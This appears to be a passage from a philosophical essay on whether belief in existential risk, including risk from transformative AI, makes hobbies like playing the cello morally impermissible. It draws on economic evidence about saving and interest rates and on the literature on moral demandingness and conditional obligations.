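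Even if B has seen A play on fifty Sundays, he can't multiply by 0.95 fifty times, because the fifty Sundays are a single habit. Once he knows that A is a cellist, seeing A practice next Sunday gives him almost no further evidence about A's view of the danger.

The word "believer" also covers people who estimate the risk very differently. Someone who thinks extinction is 80 per cent likely within twenty years and someone who thinks it is 1 per cent likely this century can both hold the priority claim. The second person has good reason to pay into a pension. If B treats the pension as a sign of doubt, he is confusing thinking a danger important with thinking it imminent.

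### Spending now

For some people, expecting an early end is a reason to play *more* music. Suppose A has 100 units of money to divide between now and old age, and her savings earn no interest. Her satisfaction in each period is the natural logarithm of what she spends, and she weights old age by p, the probability that she lives to reach it. Her best plan is to spend 100 ÷ (1 + p) now. If she is sure to survive, she spends 50 now. If p is 0.5, she spends about 67, and if p is 0.1, she spends about 91.

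This assumes that nothing A does will change p. If she could raise it from 0.1 to 0.9 by working on Sundays, playing the cello instead would be an odd choice even for a selfish person. But the $10,000 donor in the last section changed the probability of catastrophe by about one in ten billion, which is worth almost nothing to the donor's own old age but may be worth a lot to the vast number of people who could live later. So believing in the danger gives A a selfish reason to enjoy the present and an unselfish reason to work on prevention. When B sees her playing, he learns at most something about how she weighs her own interests against other people's.

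What she plays matters a little. A piece she already knows gives her pleasure this Sunday. If she took up the cello at fifty, hoping to play the Bach suites at sixty, she would be investing in a future, much as a saver does.

There is evidence that people do plan this way. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reviews several studies of individual life expectancy. When a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. In a study of Huntington's disease, people who learned earlier that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The people in these studies expected the world to carry on after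 they died, so they could still save for their children, while someone who expects human extinction doesn't have even that reason to save.

There is less evidence about dangers that everyone shares. Chow and colleagues cite a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, which found a suggestive link between greater fear of nuclear war and lower national saving. This is weak evidence because countries differ in so many other ways.

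### Reading beliefs from interest rates

Chow and colleagues wanted to know whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Investors who expect it to kill everyone have no reason to save for afterwards, and those who expect it to make everyone rich have less reason to save, because an extra pound will mean little by then. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should rise.

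The simplest version of the argument uses the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + g/σ, where r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including any chance that they won't live to see it, and σ measures how willing they are to shift spending between years. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1 per cent, growth of 1 per cent gives a real rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. In a January 2023 forum post that made an earlier version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

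The rule also shows how much fear it would take to move rates. An 80 per cent chance of extinction within twenty years, spread evenly, adds about 8 percentage points to ρ and so to the interest rate. A 10 per cent chance within fifty years, the threshold Byrnes mentioned in his critique of the Munk Debate, adds about 0.2 points. Even if all investors shared that fear, it would be very hard to detect among everything else that moves interest rates. Chow and colleagues found that real rates on inflation-linked bonds rose by about half a point on average when expected growth rose by one point. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rates.

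Economists have also questioned the logic. People save more when they fear a disaster that would leave them alive and poor, so a frightened investor may add to her pension. Chow and colleagues accept that greater uncertainty about growth can push interest rates down. In a model by Maresca (2025), people who expect transformative AI save more now for the strategic advantage that wealth will give them, yet interest rates still rise, as Chow and colleagues would predict. In a later paper by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero.

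Other doubts concern only the prosperous future. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, for example, an extra pound may stay valuable however rich they become, and they would have no reason to save less. New goods are no use to someone who expects to be dead by then, so fear of extinction should still raise rates.

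But even a clear rise wouldn't show that investors were afraid. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) use a model in which human extinction ("doom") and limitless abundance ("bliss") have identical effects on asset prices, because either would make an investor's holdings stop mattering to her. They conclude that we can't infer from prices which outcome investors expect.

Andrews and Farboodi found that rates moved the other way. The July 2026 version of their paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examines US government bond yields around 30 dates on which leading laboratories released AI models. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases that coincided with forecasters on the Metaculus website moving their predicted date for general AI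 earlier.

Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model implies that the average AI release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the annual probability investors assign to doom or bliss by 0.098 points, or did some of both. It would be strange if investors felt safer from extinction each time a laboratory released a better AI model. Andrews and Farboodi find the assumptions implausible and discuss other explanations, such as AI profits going to wealthy people who save much of their gains.

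Real rates have nevertheless risen. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, study the natural rate of interest, which is the real rate that would hold once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of it for the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Their own estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around major AI releases, where we might expect a rise if expectations about AI were responsible. They call the rise since 2020 a puzzle, but warn that the sample is short and the natural rate is hard to measure. In 2026 a Reuters columnist suggested that long-term bond markets may finally be responding to AI, but cited investment and productivity rather than fear.

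So it is hard to infer beliefs about extinction even from the behaviour of people with a great deal of money at stake. These people are also bond investors, few of whom have told anyone to stop campaigning for a hospital, and their beliefs may differ from those of people who have.

### What would be telling

B could test A's belief by offering her a loan. He gives her £100 today, and she repays £200, adjusted for inflation, if they are both still alive in twenty years. If she thinks extinction is 80 per cent likely by then, she expects to repay £40 on average and should want the loan. If she refuses, B has some reason to doubt that she believes the 80 per cent figure. If she thinks the chance is 10 per cent, she expects to repay £180, so her refusal gives him no reason to doubt her.

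Retirement saving is a similar but less clear case, because many people save only because their employer enrolled them. Ignoring the danger would reveal more about A's beliefs if acting on it required almost no sacrifice. For example, she might say that a deadly pandemic is likely within five years but own no masks. Or she might set aside £1,000 to do as much good as possible, insist that it would do most good in pandemic prevention, and then give it to the local orchestra. Selfishness and tiredness are poor explanations in these cases, so disbelief becomes a better one.

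Playing the cello on Sundays is a poor test of whether someone doubts the danger, because believers and doubters have nearly the same reasons to play. They enjoy it now, and that enjoyment doesn't depend on humanity's survival. A believer may also work better for the rest. C. S. Lewis recalled that soldiers talked less about the war the nearer they got to the front, and nobody concludes that they doubted the danger from the shells. It would be different if someone who tracked asteroids for a living left her post during an alert to practise.

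## When the stakes are vast, can a hobby still be permissible?

B's rejection argument is valid, so A has to deny one of its premises to keep the priority claim. She can deny that the priority of existential risk would make music wrong, or she can agree that it would and conclude that music is wrong.

B needs a moral principle to get from the priority claim to a conclusion about right and wrong. The obvious one is that people must always do whatever has the best results. Philosophers call this view consequentialism, and utilitarianism is its best-known version. If consequentialism is true, A is wrong to play the cello on Sundays whenever she could do more good by doing something else.

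But then the argument has little to do with existential risk. If every threat to humanity vanished and fighting malaria became the best use of A's time, the same principle would require her to stop playing and raise money for bednets. B is sure that playing isn't wrong, so he would have to conclude that malaria has no priority either. He could say the same about clean water, literacy and every other cause, and would have to conclude that no cause does the most good. But some cause must do the most good, or tie for it, so his reasoning must be wrong. If playing music is permissible, B has instead refuted the principle that people must always do what is best.

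His objection better fits arguments that present concern for the future as a duty from the start. In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) describes longtermism as the view that present persons ought to promote the value of the far future. If such a duty had no limit, the fact that there is nothing wrong with spending time on music would count against it.

B can also improve his argument by granting that ordinary good causes leave room for hobbies, but saying that existential risk is different because so much is at stake. To assess this, we need to know what makes hobbies permissible and whether large enough stakes cancel that permission. Philosophers have mostly discussed these questions with famine in mind.

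### Condemning the cello

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), Peter Singer imagined a child drowning in a pond. Almost everyone agrees that you must save the child, even if it means dirtying your clothes. Singer's principle was that we ought to prevent very bad things when we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. He argued that someone who could save a life by donating to famine relief is in much the same position, although the person in danger is far away. Singer preferred an even stronger duty, to keep giving until another gift would hurt you as much as it helped the recipient. That could leave you about as poor as the people you were helping.

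If A passed a drowning child on her way to a rehearsal, she would have to miss the rehearsal to save the child. It is less clear that she would have to give up music for life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that the pond case can't support Singer's stronger duty. To support it, he would need a case in which you clearly had to give up something like both your legs to save the child, and people don't agree that you would have to.

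The encyclopedia also describes a case that challenges the argument from rescuing a child in a pond to giving to charity. You are on your way to make an urgent donation that will save two lives when you see a child drowning, and you don't have time to do both. If rescuing and donating came under the same duty, you should walk past the child and save the two. Many people think that would be wrong, which suggests that we have a special duty of rescue, stronger than the general duty to do good. Work on existential risk looks even less like a rescue than famine relief does, since A can't say whom she is saving and will almost certainly save no one on any given Sunday.

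Other philosophers defend extreme demands without relying on the pond. In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, Kagan (1984) accepts that ordinary intuitions conflict with the idea that morality may require any sacrifice, however large. He finds several attempts to justify those intuitions inadequate and suggests that the intuitions may be mistaken. In a later book he argued that everyone recognises a duty to promote the good as at least part of morality, so anyone who claims permission to do less has to justify it. If he is right that nobody can, then playing the cello is wrong, and B's argument fails because its premise about music is false.

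The permission may not need this kind of explanation. Most people are surer that A needn't die to save two strangers than of any theory that says she must. Kagan's defenders can reply that comfortable people have an interest in finding this obvious, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar suspicion. But this reply is about motives, much like B's doubts about A's sincerity, and people with bad motives can still be right.

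David Sobel has defended demanding views in another way. If A may play while a child dies of malaria, the child pays far more for A's permission than A would pay for a duty to help. So why call only the duty demanding? Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, thinks this reply may work for poverty but not for the far future. What we do about long-term risks changes who is born later, so people who live in a worse future would usually not have existed in the better one. It is therefore hard to say which of them A burdens by playing. Meanwhile, a duty to spend her evenings on the far future takes help away from the child with malaria. Mogensen had been especially struck by Sobel's reply, and losing it inclines him to find utilitarianism less plausible. (People alive now can still complain if extinction kills them, but there are far fewer of them.)

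### What is missing from a saint's life

A consequentialist might let A keep her cello because it helps her work better. Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, thinks a hobby allowed on these terms is not a proper hobby. A utilitarian may spend a carefully monitored amount of time on music if she is ready to give it up as soon as it stops serving the general happiness. People who love roses love them for their beauty and delicacy, and Wolf doubts that anyone can love them properly while checking whether they still contribute enough to the general happiness.

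Susan Wolf's "Moral Saints" is about people whose every action is as morally good as possible. A saint who spends all his time feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam is not reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving his backhand. No one needs any particular one of these to live well, but Wolf finds a life with no such interests "strangely barren". She suspects that a saint who gives up his pleasures gladly never loved them, and that one who misses them suffers from something like self-hatred.

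In *Saints*, Adams (1984) replies that real saints aren't like this. St Francis was eccentric, Gandhi offended people by being truthful when he could have been nice, and saints tend to have an exceptional capacity for joy. In *What Moral Saints Look Like*, Carbonell (2009) also examines an actual saint's life and concludes that it isn't so bad. These replies make sainthood more attractive, but even a joyful saint may have no time for hobbies such as playing the oboe.

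Wolf's own concession raises a more serious difficulty. She says that the happiness A and her neighbours would gain from a more rounded life is "pathetically small" beside what A could achieve by caring for the sick and starving, so it is hard to see how the barrenness of a saint's life could justify playing the cello. Wolf doesn't claim that it does so morally. She thinks Mother Teresa is a morally better person than Katharine Hepburn, but that it is as rational and as good to take Hepburn as a role model. She says that any justification of haute cuisine rests on a decision not to justify every activity against morally better alternatives.

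Wolf also writes that it isn't immoral to be an excellent cellist, because common-sense morality doesn't tell people to become saints. This helps A, but Kagan would ask why common-sense morality is right about that. Wolf explains why we would want permission to play, but mostly assumes we have it.

Bernard Williams objected that consequentialism makes people treat their own projects as no more important than anyone else's, even the projects that make them who they are. In one of his examples, George is a chemist who hates chemical weapons and is offered a job at a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and the weapons will arrive sooner. Williams thought it absurd to require George to accept the job for that reason.

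The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that George thinks taking the job would be wrong, not just that he may turn it down. A doesn't claim that giving up the cello would be wrong, so we can learn little about her from his example. And if she only plays on Sundays, the cello may not be part of who she is in the way Williams had in mind. Most people would say that she may play anyway, just as she may watch television.

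### Is the emergency to blame?

Elizabeth Ashford and Peter Railton reply to objections like Williams's by blaming the state of the world. Ashford describes widespread extreme poverty as a constant emergency, and both think that consequentialism would interfere much less with people's projects in a better world. On this view, A would be free to play in such a world.

Mogensen doubts this, because a duty to the future can be extremely demanding even when there is no emergency. He uses a simple economic model in which everyone within a generation is equally rich, and each generation decides how much of its output to save for later ones. The share it should save, if it counts all generations equally, is roughly

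s = (r − δ) ÷ (η × r)

where r is the return on savings, δ is the chance of extinction in each period, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With a return of 4 per cent, an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent and η at 1, the share is 0.039 ÷ 0.04, or 97.5 per cent. Each generation may consume only the remaining 2.5 per cent of its output, although later generations have far more to consume because earlier ones saved.

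The model is crude, and some economists object that it leaves out productivity growth that doesn't come from saving, which would lower the figure. James Mirrlees's more realistic version gave up to 50 per cent. We could also raise η to 2, so that the consumption of richer future people counts for less, which brings the share down to about 49 per cent. But this makes A's duty to today's poor stricter, so that it demands more than the duty to the future did. Mogensen calculates that someone who consumes $36,000 a year would then have to give up as much as half of it to prevent a 1 per cent fall in consumption for someone who consumes $360.

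Rejecting consequentialism doesn't guarantee that A may spend her Sundays playing the cello either. The philosopher W. D. Ross believed in separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but he also held that when none of these applies, we must do as much good as we can. None of them applies to A's choice to play the cello, so on Ross's view she should be doing something more useful. A more lenient rule that required only two thirds of the good she could do would still demand an enormous amount, regardless of how much she would have to give up.

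### Fair shares and full lives

Liam Murphy proposes that A need do only what she would have to do if everyone else did their part. If every rich person gave a little, poverty relief would not require much of any of them, so A doesn't have to give more to make up for those who give too little.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that is awkward for Murphy's view. Two people could together save a third person's life for $20, but one of them refuses to pay his $10 share. On Murphy's view, the other has no duty to pay the full $20, though surely she should.

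Mogensen thinks that limiting people's duties to their fair share also gives them little protection from the demands of the far future. With poverty, A would have to do more because others do less, but with existential risk she may have to do more because others will do more. If later generations will be reckless, humanity probably won't last long whatever A does, but if they will be careful, getting through this century is worth far more, so A has more reason to help. A also can't easily excuse herself by saying that earlier generations did less than their share when they built nuclear weapons and left her with the danger. Murphy's reason for not making up for others is that they still have the duty and should fulfil it themselves, which earlier generations can't do if they are dead.

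Still, the fair share for each person alive now might be small. In Greaves and Tarsney's calculations, the best level of spending on existential risk ranged from just under 0.25 per cent of world income to about 71 per cent, depending on how much good the spending does. If everyone paid the same proportion, someone earning £30,000 would owe between about £75 a year, which she would hardly notice, and £21,300. So playing the cello may be permissible under Murphy's principle after all, but only if the returns on spending to prevent extinction fall quickly.

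Garrett Cullity's argument starts from the people A would help. Suppose A must not spend $1,000 on her own pleasures because the money could save others. Once saved, those people will want to spend some of what they have on pleasures too. If that is wrong for A, it must also be wrong for them, and A can hardly have a duty to help people do wrong. Cullity concludes that both they and A may spend some of their money on themselves.

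Richard Arneson objects that this confuses what is right with what is good. Even if the recipients act wrongly by enjoying themselves, their enjoyment makes their lives better. It is also likely to be greater than A's, because they start with much less. So A can have a good reason to give them the money whether or not they ought to pass it on.

Cullity's argument has a further weakness when A is trying to prevent extinction. Suppose she gives up her Sundays so that people can play the cello in 2300. If humanity is safe by then, they could play without neglecting any danger, so playing might be fine for them even if it is wrong for her, much as it is fine to picnic beside the pond once the child is out of the water. Cullity has a point about her motives, since she would have little reason to protect a future full of people who must never enjoy it, but this doesn't show that she may enjoy a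 hobby now.

### Scheffler's multiplier

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, tries to give the explanation Kagan asks for. He agrees that A may always do what is best overall but denies that she always has to. He argues that she has a prerogative, a permission to give her own life and projects more weight than an impartial view would. He grounds this prerogative in human psychology. People care about their own projects out of proportion to their impartial value, and he thinks an adequate morality should reflect this.

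A multiplier, M, is one way to make this precise. A may keep a project if its value to her, times M, is at least as great as the good she forgoes. Suppose an evening with the cello is worth 1 to her, and M is 100. She may play if helping with the hospital campaign would have done 50 units of good, because 1 × 100 is more than 50, but not if it would have done 101.

Now suppose an evening's work would cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁵, and 10²⁰ lives are at stake. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁵ × 10²⁰, or 100,000 lives. Even if saving a life were worth only as much as one evening of music, the good A forgoes would be a thousand times what her prerogative covers. A reduction of 10⁻¹⁵ is also modest, since ten cents would buy one that size on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate for AI safety.

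Saving a life is worth much more than an evening of music. The table uses an illustrative ratio of 10,000 to one.

| What A could do instead | Expected lives saved | Good forgone, in cello evenings | Smallest M that lets her play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the hospital campaign | – | 50 | 50 |
| Earn $100 for bednets | 0.025 | 250 | 250 |
| Cut extinction risk by 10⁻¹⁵, counting only the 8 billion people alive now | 0.000008 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
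| The same, with 10¹⁴ future lives | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The same, with 10¹⁶ future lives | 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, with 10²⁰ future lives | 100,000 | 1 billion | 1 billion |

An M of 100 is too low to permit A to play even when the alternative is bednets, so the problem arises at stakes far lower than those of existential risk. An M of 250 would permit her to play in that case, but the last row requires an M of a billion. If only people alive now count, however, A would do more good by playing than by cutting the risk by 10⁻¹⁵, so she needs no prerogative.

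Mogensen makes the same point about A's life. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk was worth a hundred million lives, so A may refuse to die for a slightly larger reduction only if she values her own life more than a hundred million strangers' lives. If we also give a 1 per cent chance to a future of space settlement and digital minds, a reduction of 10⁻²⁰ is worth 10²⁰ lives on Bostrom's figures. A would then have to value her own life more than 10²⁰ strangers' lives.

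Mogensen shows that a huge multiplier can't be defended as giving sensible answers. With a multiplier of k, A has no duty to accept a risk of death greater than n ÷ k to save n people for certain. If k is 10²⁰, she may refuse any risk above 8 × 10⁻¹¹ to save all eight billion people alive. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of death from driving 500 miles at one in a million. At that rate, A could refuse to drive more than about 65 metres to save everyone on Earth.

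A large multiplier also strengthens an older objection to Scheffler. His theory permits A to favour herself but has no rule against harming people. If she may let others die to protect her interests, it seems she may also kill them for the same reason. With M at a billion, she could kill 100,000 people to keep one evening free. Scheffler later modified the prerogative to avoid an objection from Kagan and others. Most philosophers who want such a permission would add a rule against killing anyway.

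### A limit on the total

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, suggests that a person could perhaps be permitted to save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but not his own umbrella. A single evening with the cello is more like the umbrella, while a lifetime of music may be closer to the arm. If we apply the multiplier to each evening separately, A gives up every evening and so loses a lifetime of music.

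This suggests putting a limit on the total sacrifice that morality can require of A. Say she has 300 free evenings a year and the limit is 100. Once she has spent 100 evenings on good works, she may play on the other 200, whether each of them would have done 50 units of good, 100,000 or 10²⁰, because the rule doesn't compare her playing with the good she forgoes. By contrast, with a multiplier of 100 and work worth 100,000 every evening, she would have to work on all 300.

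A limit also lets A decide what to give up, because it applies to her total sacrifice. For example, she could donate more money and keep her Sundays, or give up her holidays to practise.

However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that once A has reached her limit, she needn't spend even $1 to save a drowning child. This looks even worse when applied to existential risk. If A could prevent human extinction by getting up from her cello and pressing a button, a strict limit would allow her to stay seated. The limit ignores how much is at stake, which is why it both protects her from vast demands and excuses her from pressing the button.

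Theron Pummer has proposed that A's permission instead get stronger the more she has already sacrificed. Suppose M starts at 100 and doubles with each evening she gives up. After 10 evenings it is 102,400, and after 24 it is about 1.7 billion, which is large enough for every row of the table. So A could go back to the cello within a month. But she could also refuse to give up one minute of a three-hour evening to save 900 people. If M rises by only 100 with each evening, it takes ten million evenings to reach a billion. The encyclopedia suggests limiting how strong the permission can get, so that A must always save a life when doing so requires almost no sacrifice. But if M can't grow beyond a few thousand, it is again too small for the last row of the table.

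A better repair may be to keep the limit but make an exception for trivial sacrifices. A would then have to press the button, but could go on playing when the alternative was another evening of work. The exception is untidy, because trivial sacrifices can add up and we would have to decide how much effort counts as trivial. But it fits what many people seem to believe, that we must carry out easy rescues but don't have to spend our whole lives rescuing people.

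The limit is also hard to set. Greaves and MacAskill think that even if there is one, neither society nor the vast majority of people in rich countries are anywhere near it. If so, A may have a hobby, but she might also have a lot of work to do.

### Do very high stakes override the permission?

In the improved version of B's argument, existential risk, unlike literacy or malaria, has stakes high enough to cancel the permission to play. B could borrow the Stakes Principle, which Greaves and MacAskill use to argue from claims about value to claims about duty. They allow that some permissions might hold whatever the stakes, such as the permission to save one's own child, and that some acts, such as torture, might always be wrong. But minor permissions give way when the stakes are high enough. They suggest that in wartime people may lose the right to consume luxuries, to live with their families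 and even to avoid serious danger.

If that is true, B can say that the priority of existential risk would make music wrong without having to say the same about every other cause. His argument then no longer proves too much, but it has another problem.

Suppose the house next door may be on fire, with people inside whom A could rescue. B reasons that if it were on fire, it would be wrong for A to sit playing the cello. He thinks it isn't wrong for her to play, so he concludes that the house isn't on fire. The argument is valid and its first premise is true, but B should still look out of the window. He believes playing is harmless because he assumes nothing terrible is happening. If the stakes can override A's permission to play, B can't know she has it until he knows the stakes, so he can't use her permission to show that the stakes are low.

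B could answer that he is sure A may play no matter how high the stakes are. But then he has to give up his first premise, because he is denying that any stakes could make her playing wrong.

The wartime comparison also seems unlikely to apply to A's whole life. People accept rationing because they expect the war to end. In Mogensen's savings model, by contrast, every generation has to save the same share of its output, however rich it has become. A permission that lapses during an emergency is still worth having, but A could never use hers if the emergency lasted as long as humanity had a great future to lose.

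In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle and also argues that, because our choices affect who will be born, we may not have a duty to make a choice just because it would make the future better. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same argument would count against climate policy, which also changes who is born. Most of the damage from climate change will fall on people who don't yet exist, but governments clearly ought to act on it. Heikkinen advises defenders of longtermism to argue directly against moral views on which tiny benefits to many people don't add up, instead of trying to accommodate those views.

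The forum post *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* calls the principle "extremely modest", since even moderate opponents of consequentialism accept that high enough stakes override serious prohibitions. But it also suggests that a reason can be decisive without creating a duty, because good people want to act well, not just avoid doing wrong. On this view, A could have a decisive reason to spend Sunday on pandemic research and still do nothing wrong by playing. B's first premise would then be false even if the stakes settled what A should do.

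This may not comfort A much, because she would still be making a mistake every Sunday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to similar views, which is that someone can decline to do more than her duty without acting against reason. If that is right, A's prerogative has to make playing a reasonable choice as well as protect her from blame.

*The Tyranny of Existential Risk* illustrates how hard it is to escape the argument by lowering the stakes. One of its ten responses is that aliens may already occupy most of the universe, leaving much less for humanity to settle. Its reply is that even someone 99.999 per cent sure of this still has an enormous future to protect. In the cello example, that near-certainty would cut the expected lives from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁵, so an evening's work would save one life instead of 100,000. One life is still worth 10,000 evenings of music, far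 beyond an M of 100. Another response is to give up demanding moral theories and live for pleasure. But a hedonist with any hope of living forever might have to devote everything to achieving it.

None of the ten responses appeals to a prerogative or a limit on sacrifice. According to the essay, even a plain belief in saving lives is very demanding. But A can believe that saving lives is good, and that she could do the most good by saving future lives, without believing that she must spend every evening on it.

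## If a hobby is permissible, is work on a less important problem permissible too?

The permission argument isn't enough to defend B's hospital campaign. If it is sound, the campaign isn't wrong merely because it matters less than human survival, but it could still be wrong for another reason. So B may try a longer version:

1. A may play the cello on Sundays.
2. The hospital campaign does more good than playing the cello, and it harms nobody.
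3. If an act is permissible, any harmless act that does more good is permissible too.
4. So the hospital campaign is permissible.

The third premise is that if A may spend an evening on herself, B may spend one on the sick. This sounds like common sense, but A's permission to play seems to depend on what she would lose by stopping. B is giving up his evening in any case. If work on pandemics would take the same evening and he would like it just as much, he would lose nothing by switching, so A's justification doesn't apply to him.

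### One child or two

Joe Horton, in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), discusses a choice with the same structure. Two children are about to die. You can do nothing, save one of them at the cost of both your arms, or save both of them at the same cost. Three judgements about the case seem right:

- You may do nothing, because saving anyone would cost you your arms.
- It would be wrong to save only one child, because saving both would cost you no more.
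- Even so, it isn't true that you ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

But if doing nothing is permissible and saving only one child is wrong, it seems you ought to do nothing rather than save only one. Horton imagines a rescuer who dislikes one of the children and would give up his arms to save the other, but won't save both. We would apparently have to advise him to keep his arms and let both children die.

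If it is wrong to save only one child, B's third premise is false, because saving one child harms nobody and does more good than doing nothing, which is permissible.

On Horton's solution, whether you may do nothing depends on what you are willing to do. If you aren't willing to lose your arms for either child, you may do nothing. If you are willing to lose them for one child, you ought to save both, or at least save one if you won't save both. Wang (2024), in *Conditional Obligation, Permissibility, and the All or Nothing Problem*, explains that Horton has in mind what you could say to the people affected. If you were willing to lose your arms for the first child, you can't tell the second that saving her would have been too great a sacrifice. On this view, A may keep her Sundays because she isn't willing to give them up for anyone, but B is willing to give his evenings to strangers, so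 he ought to give them where they do the most good.

Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, finds two difficulties with Horton's solution. First, it implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others can ever go beyond the call of duty, because their willingness to make it already made it a duty. The second difficulty concerns two people who keep their arms and let the children die. One was willing to help all along but loved his arms too much, and the other was never willing. Horton's solution implies that only the willing one acted wrongly, and Pummer finds it odd that a scrooge should have fewer duties.

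Pummer keeps all three judgements but rejects the step that makes them conflict, which is that you ought to do a permissible act rather than a wrong one. In his counterexample, you can press a button that saves a hundred children, or a second button that saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Pressing either one means dying in agony, so you are permitted to press neither. Pressing the first button would be wrong, because you would be letting a child lose a foot for no reason. But it would be absurd to insist that anyone who won't save the foot must let the hundred children die. Pummer concludes that if you aren't going to do the best thing, you have a conditional permission to do the next best.

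This helps B's case a little. If he certainly won't work on pandemics, he may campaign for the hospital, and A would be mistaken to tell him to stay at home instead. But it doesn't follow that he does nothing wrong, because he could have worked on pandemics.

Wang doubts that Pummer's solution covers every case. Suppose you could sacrifice your fingers either to relieve a hundred children of severe finger pain, or to do that and also save another child's life. Wang thinks relieving the pain matters less than keeping your fingers. If so, relieving it without saving the life is no better than doing nothing, and Pummer's conditional permission doesn't apply. Yet it seems that you may relieve the hundred children if you want to.

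Other philosophers defend something closer to B's third premise. Wang reports that Hui Jin denies it is wrong to save only one child, and that Jeff McMahan thinks it can be wrong and yet permissible. *Something Is Okay!*, a paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, also argues that you may help others to some extent without helping them as much as possible. It compares this to self-improvement, where someone who makes sacrifices to improve her health needn't do whatever would improve it most. But nobody else dies if she stops halfway, whereas the second child dies even though saving that child would have required no extra sacrifice.

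### Whether to give and where

Pummer had already applied this sort of reasoning to charity in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016). He cites the common example that $40,000 can either train a guide dog for one blind person in the United States or pay for operations that help two thousand people in Africa blinded by trachoma, an eye infection. Many people assume that if you may keep your money, you may also give it to any charity you like. Pummer has put the question to at least three hundred people and estimates that about half found this assumption plausible.

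In Pummer's counterexample, one runaway train is heading for one person and another for a hundred. You can stop either train, but only by sacrificing an arm. You may keep your arm, but if you give it up, you ought to save the hundred. Pummer's principle, which he calls Avoid Gratuitous Worseness, is that it is wrong to do something much worse than an alternative that requires no greater sacrifice from you, if all other things are equal. On this principle, donors have a conditional obligation to give well, which applies only if they choose to give.

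McMahan asks whether we can really believe that the only person who did any good is the only one who did wrong. Pummer answers that whether an act is wrong can depend on the alternatives. If you could reach only the track with one person on it, you would do nothing wrong by saving her. When you could have saved the hundred instead, saving her means deliberately refusing to do much more good at no greater sacrifice to yourself. He gives a similar answer to donors who say the money is theirs. A right to $1,000 doesn't make it permissible to save one stranger with it when you could save a hundred instead.

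One worry is that donors who accept this will avoid wrongdoing by giving nothing. Pummer doubts that they will, and adds that the best charities do so much more good that a small proportion of donors switching to them would make up for the rest giving nothing. Suppose 2,000 people were each about to pay for a guide dog. If one of them paid for eye operations instead and the other 1,999 gave nothing, just as many blind people would get help. Pummer also suggests that giving nothing might itself be wrong if a donor does so only to avoid giving badly.

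### Sinclair's objection

Thomas Sinclair (2018), in *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?*, thinks Pummer and Horton reject consequentialism only half-heartedly. A half-hearted non-consequentialist, in his sense, presumes that people should do the most good and excuses them only when that would require a large sacrifice. A thoroughgoing non-consequentialist instead starts by asking what duties she has and who has a claim on her help. According to Wang, Sinclair accepts a conditional duty to do more good when people have a claim to the benefits, but not when the benefits go beyond anything they can claim.

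If Sinclair is right, it matters what B's campaign would provide. Patients who would die without a nearby hospital may well have a claim to help. But nobody has a claim to a freshly painted waiting room, so a volunteer who would have painted it may plant trees in the park instead. It is harder to say what claims existential risk involves. Extinction would kill people who are alive now, and they can surely claim some protection. But most of the lives in Bostrom's calculation belong to people who will never exist if humanity dies out, and it is hard to see how anyone could have a claim to be created.

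In their joint talk *Suboptimal charity*, Horton and Pummer replied that the counterintuitive implications Sinclair had found aren't reasons to reject their view, and argued that they could revise their arguments so that both consequentialists and non-consequentialists could accept them. Their general principle, which they call Costless Good in *Effective altruism for everyone*, is that it is wrong to incur a cost to promote one good when you could promote a greater good at the same cost. They acknowledge that this principle is controversial and offer a less controversial one, Costless Aid. If Costless Aid covers only aid to people in need, it would still apply to the guide dog and the eye operations, but perhaps not to a gift to an orchestra.

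### A donor, a researcher and a volunteer

According to Gordon-Solmon (2020), the rescuer's prerogative protects only her interest in keeping her arms, so once she gives them up, she has to save both children. We can likewise ask what anyone working on a less important problem would lose by switching to a more important one.

A donor who has set aside $1,000 for charity, and who cares equally about the charities she is considering, would lose nothing by choosing the one that does more good. On Pummer's figures, her money would pay for fifty eye operations or a fortieth of a guide dog. The comparison with music doesn't justify choosing the guide dog, because A would lose her Sundays with the cello, while the donor gives up $1,000 whichever charity she chooses.

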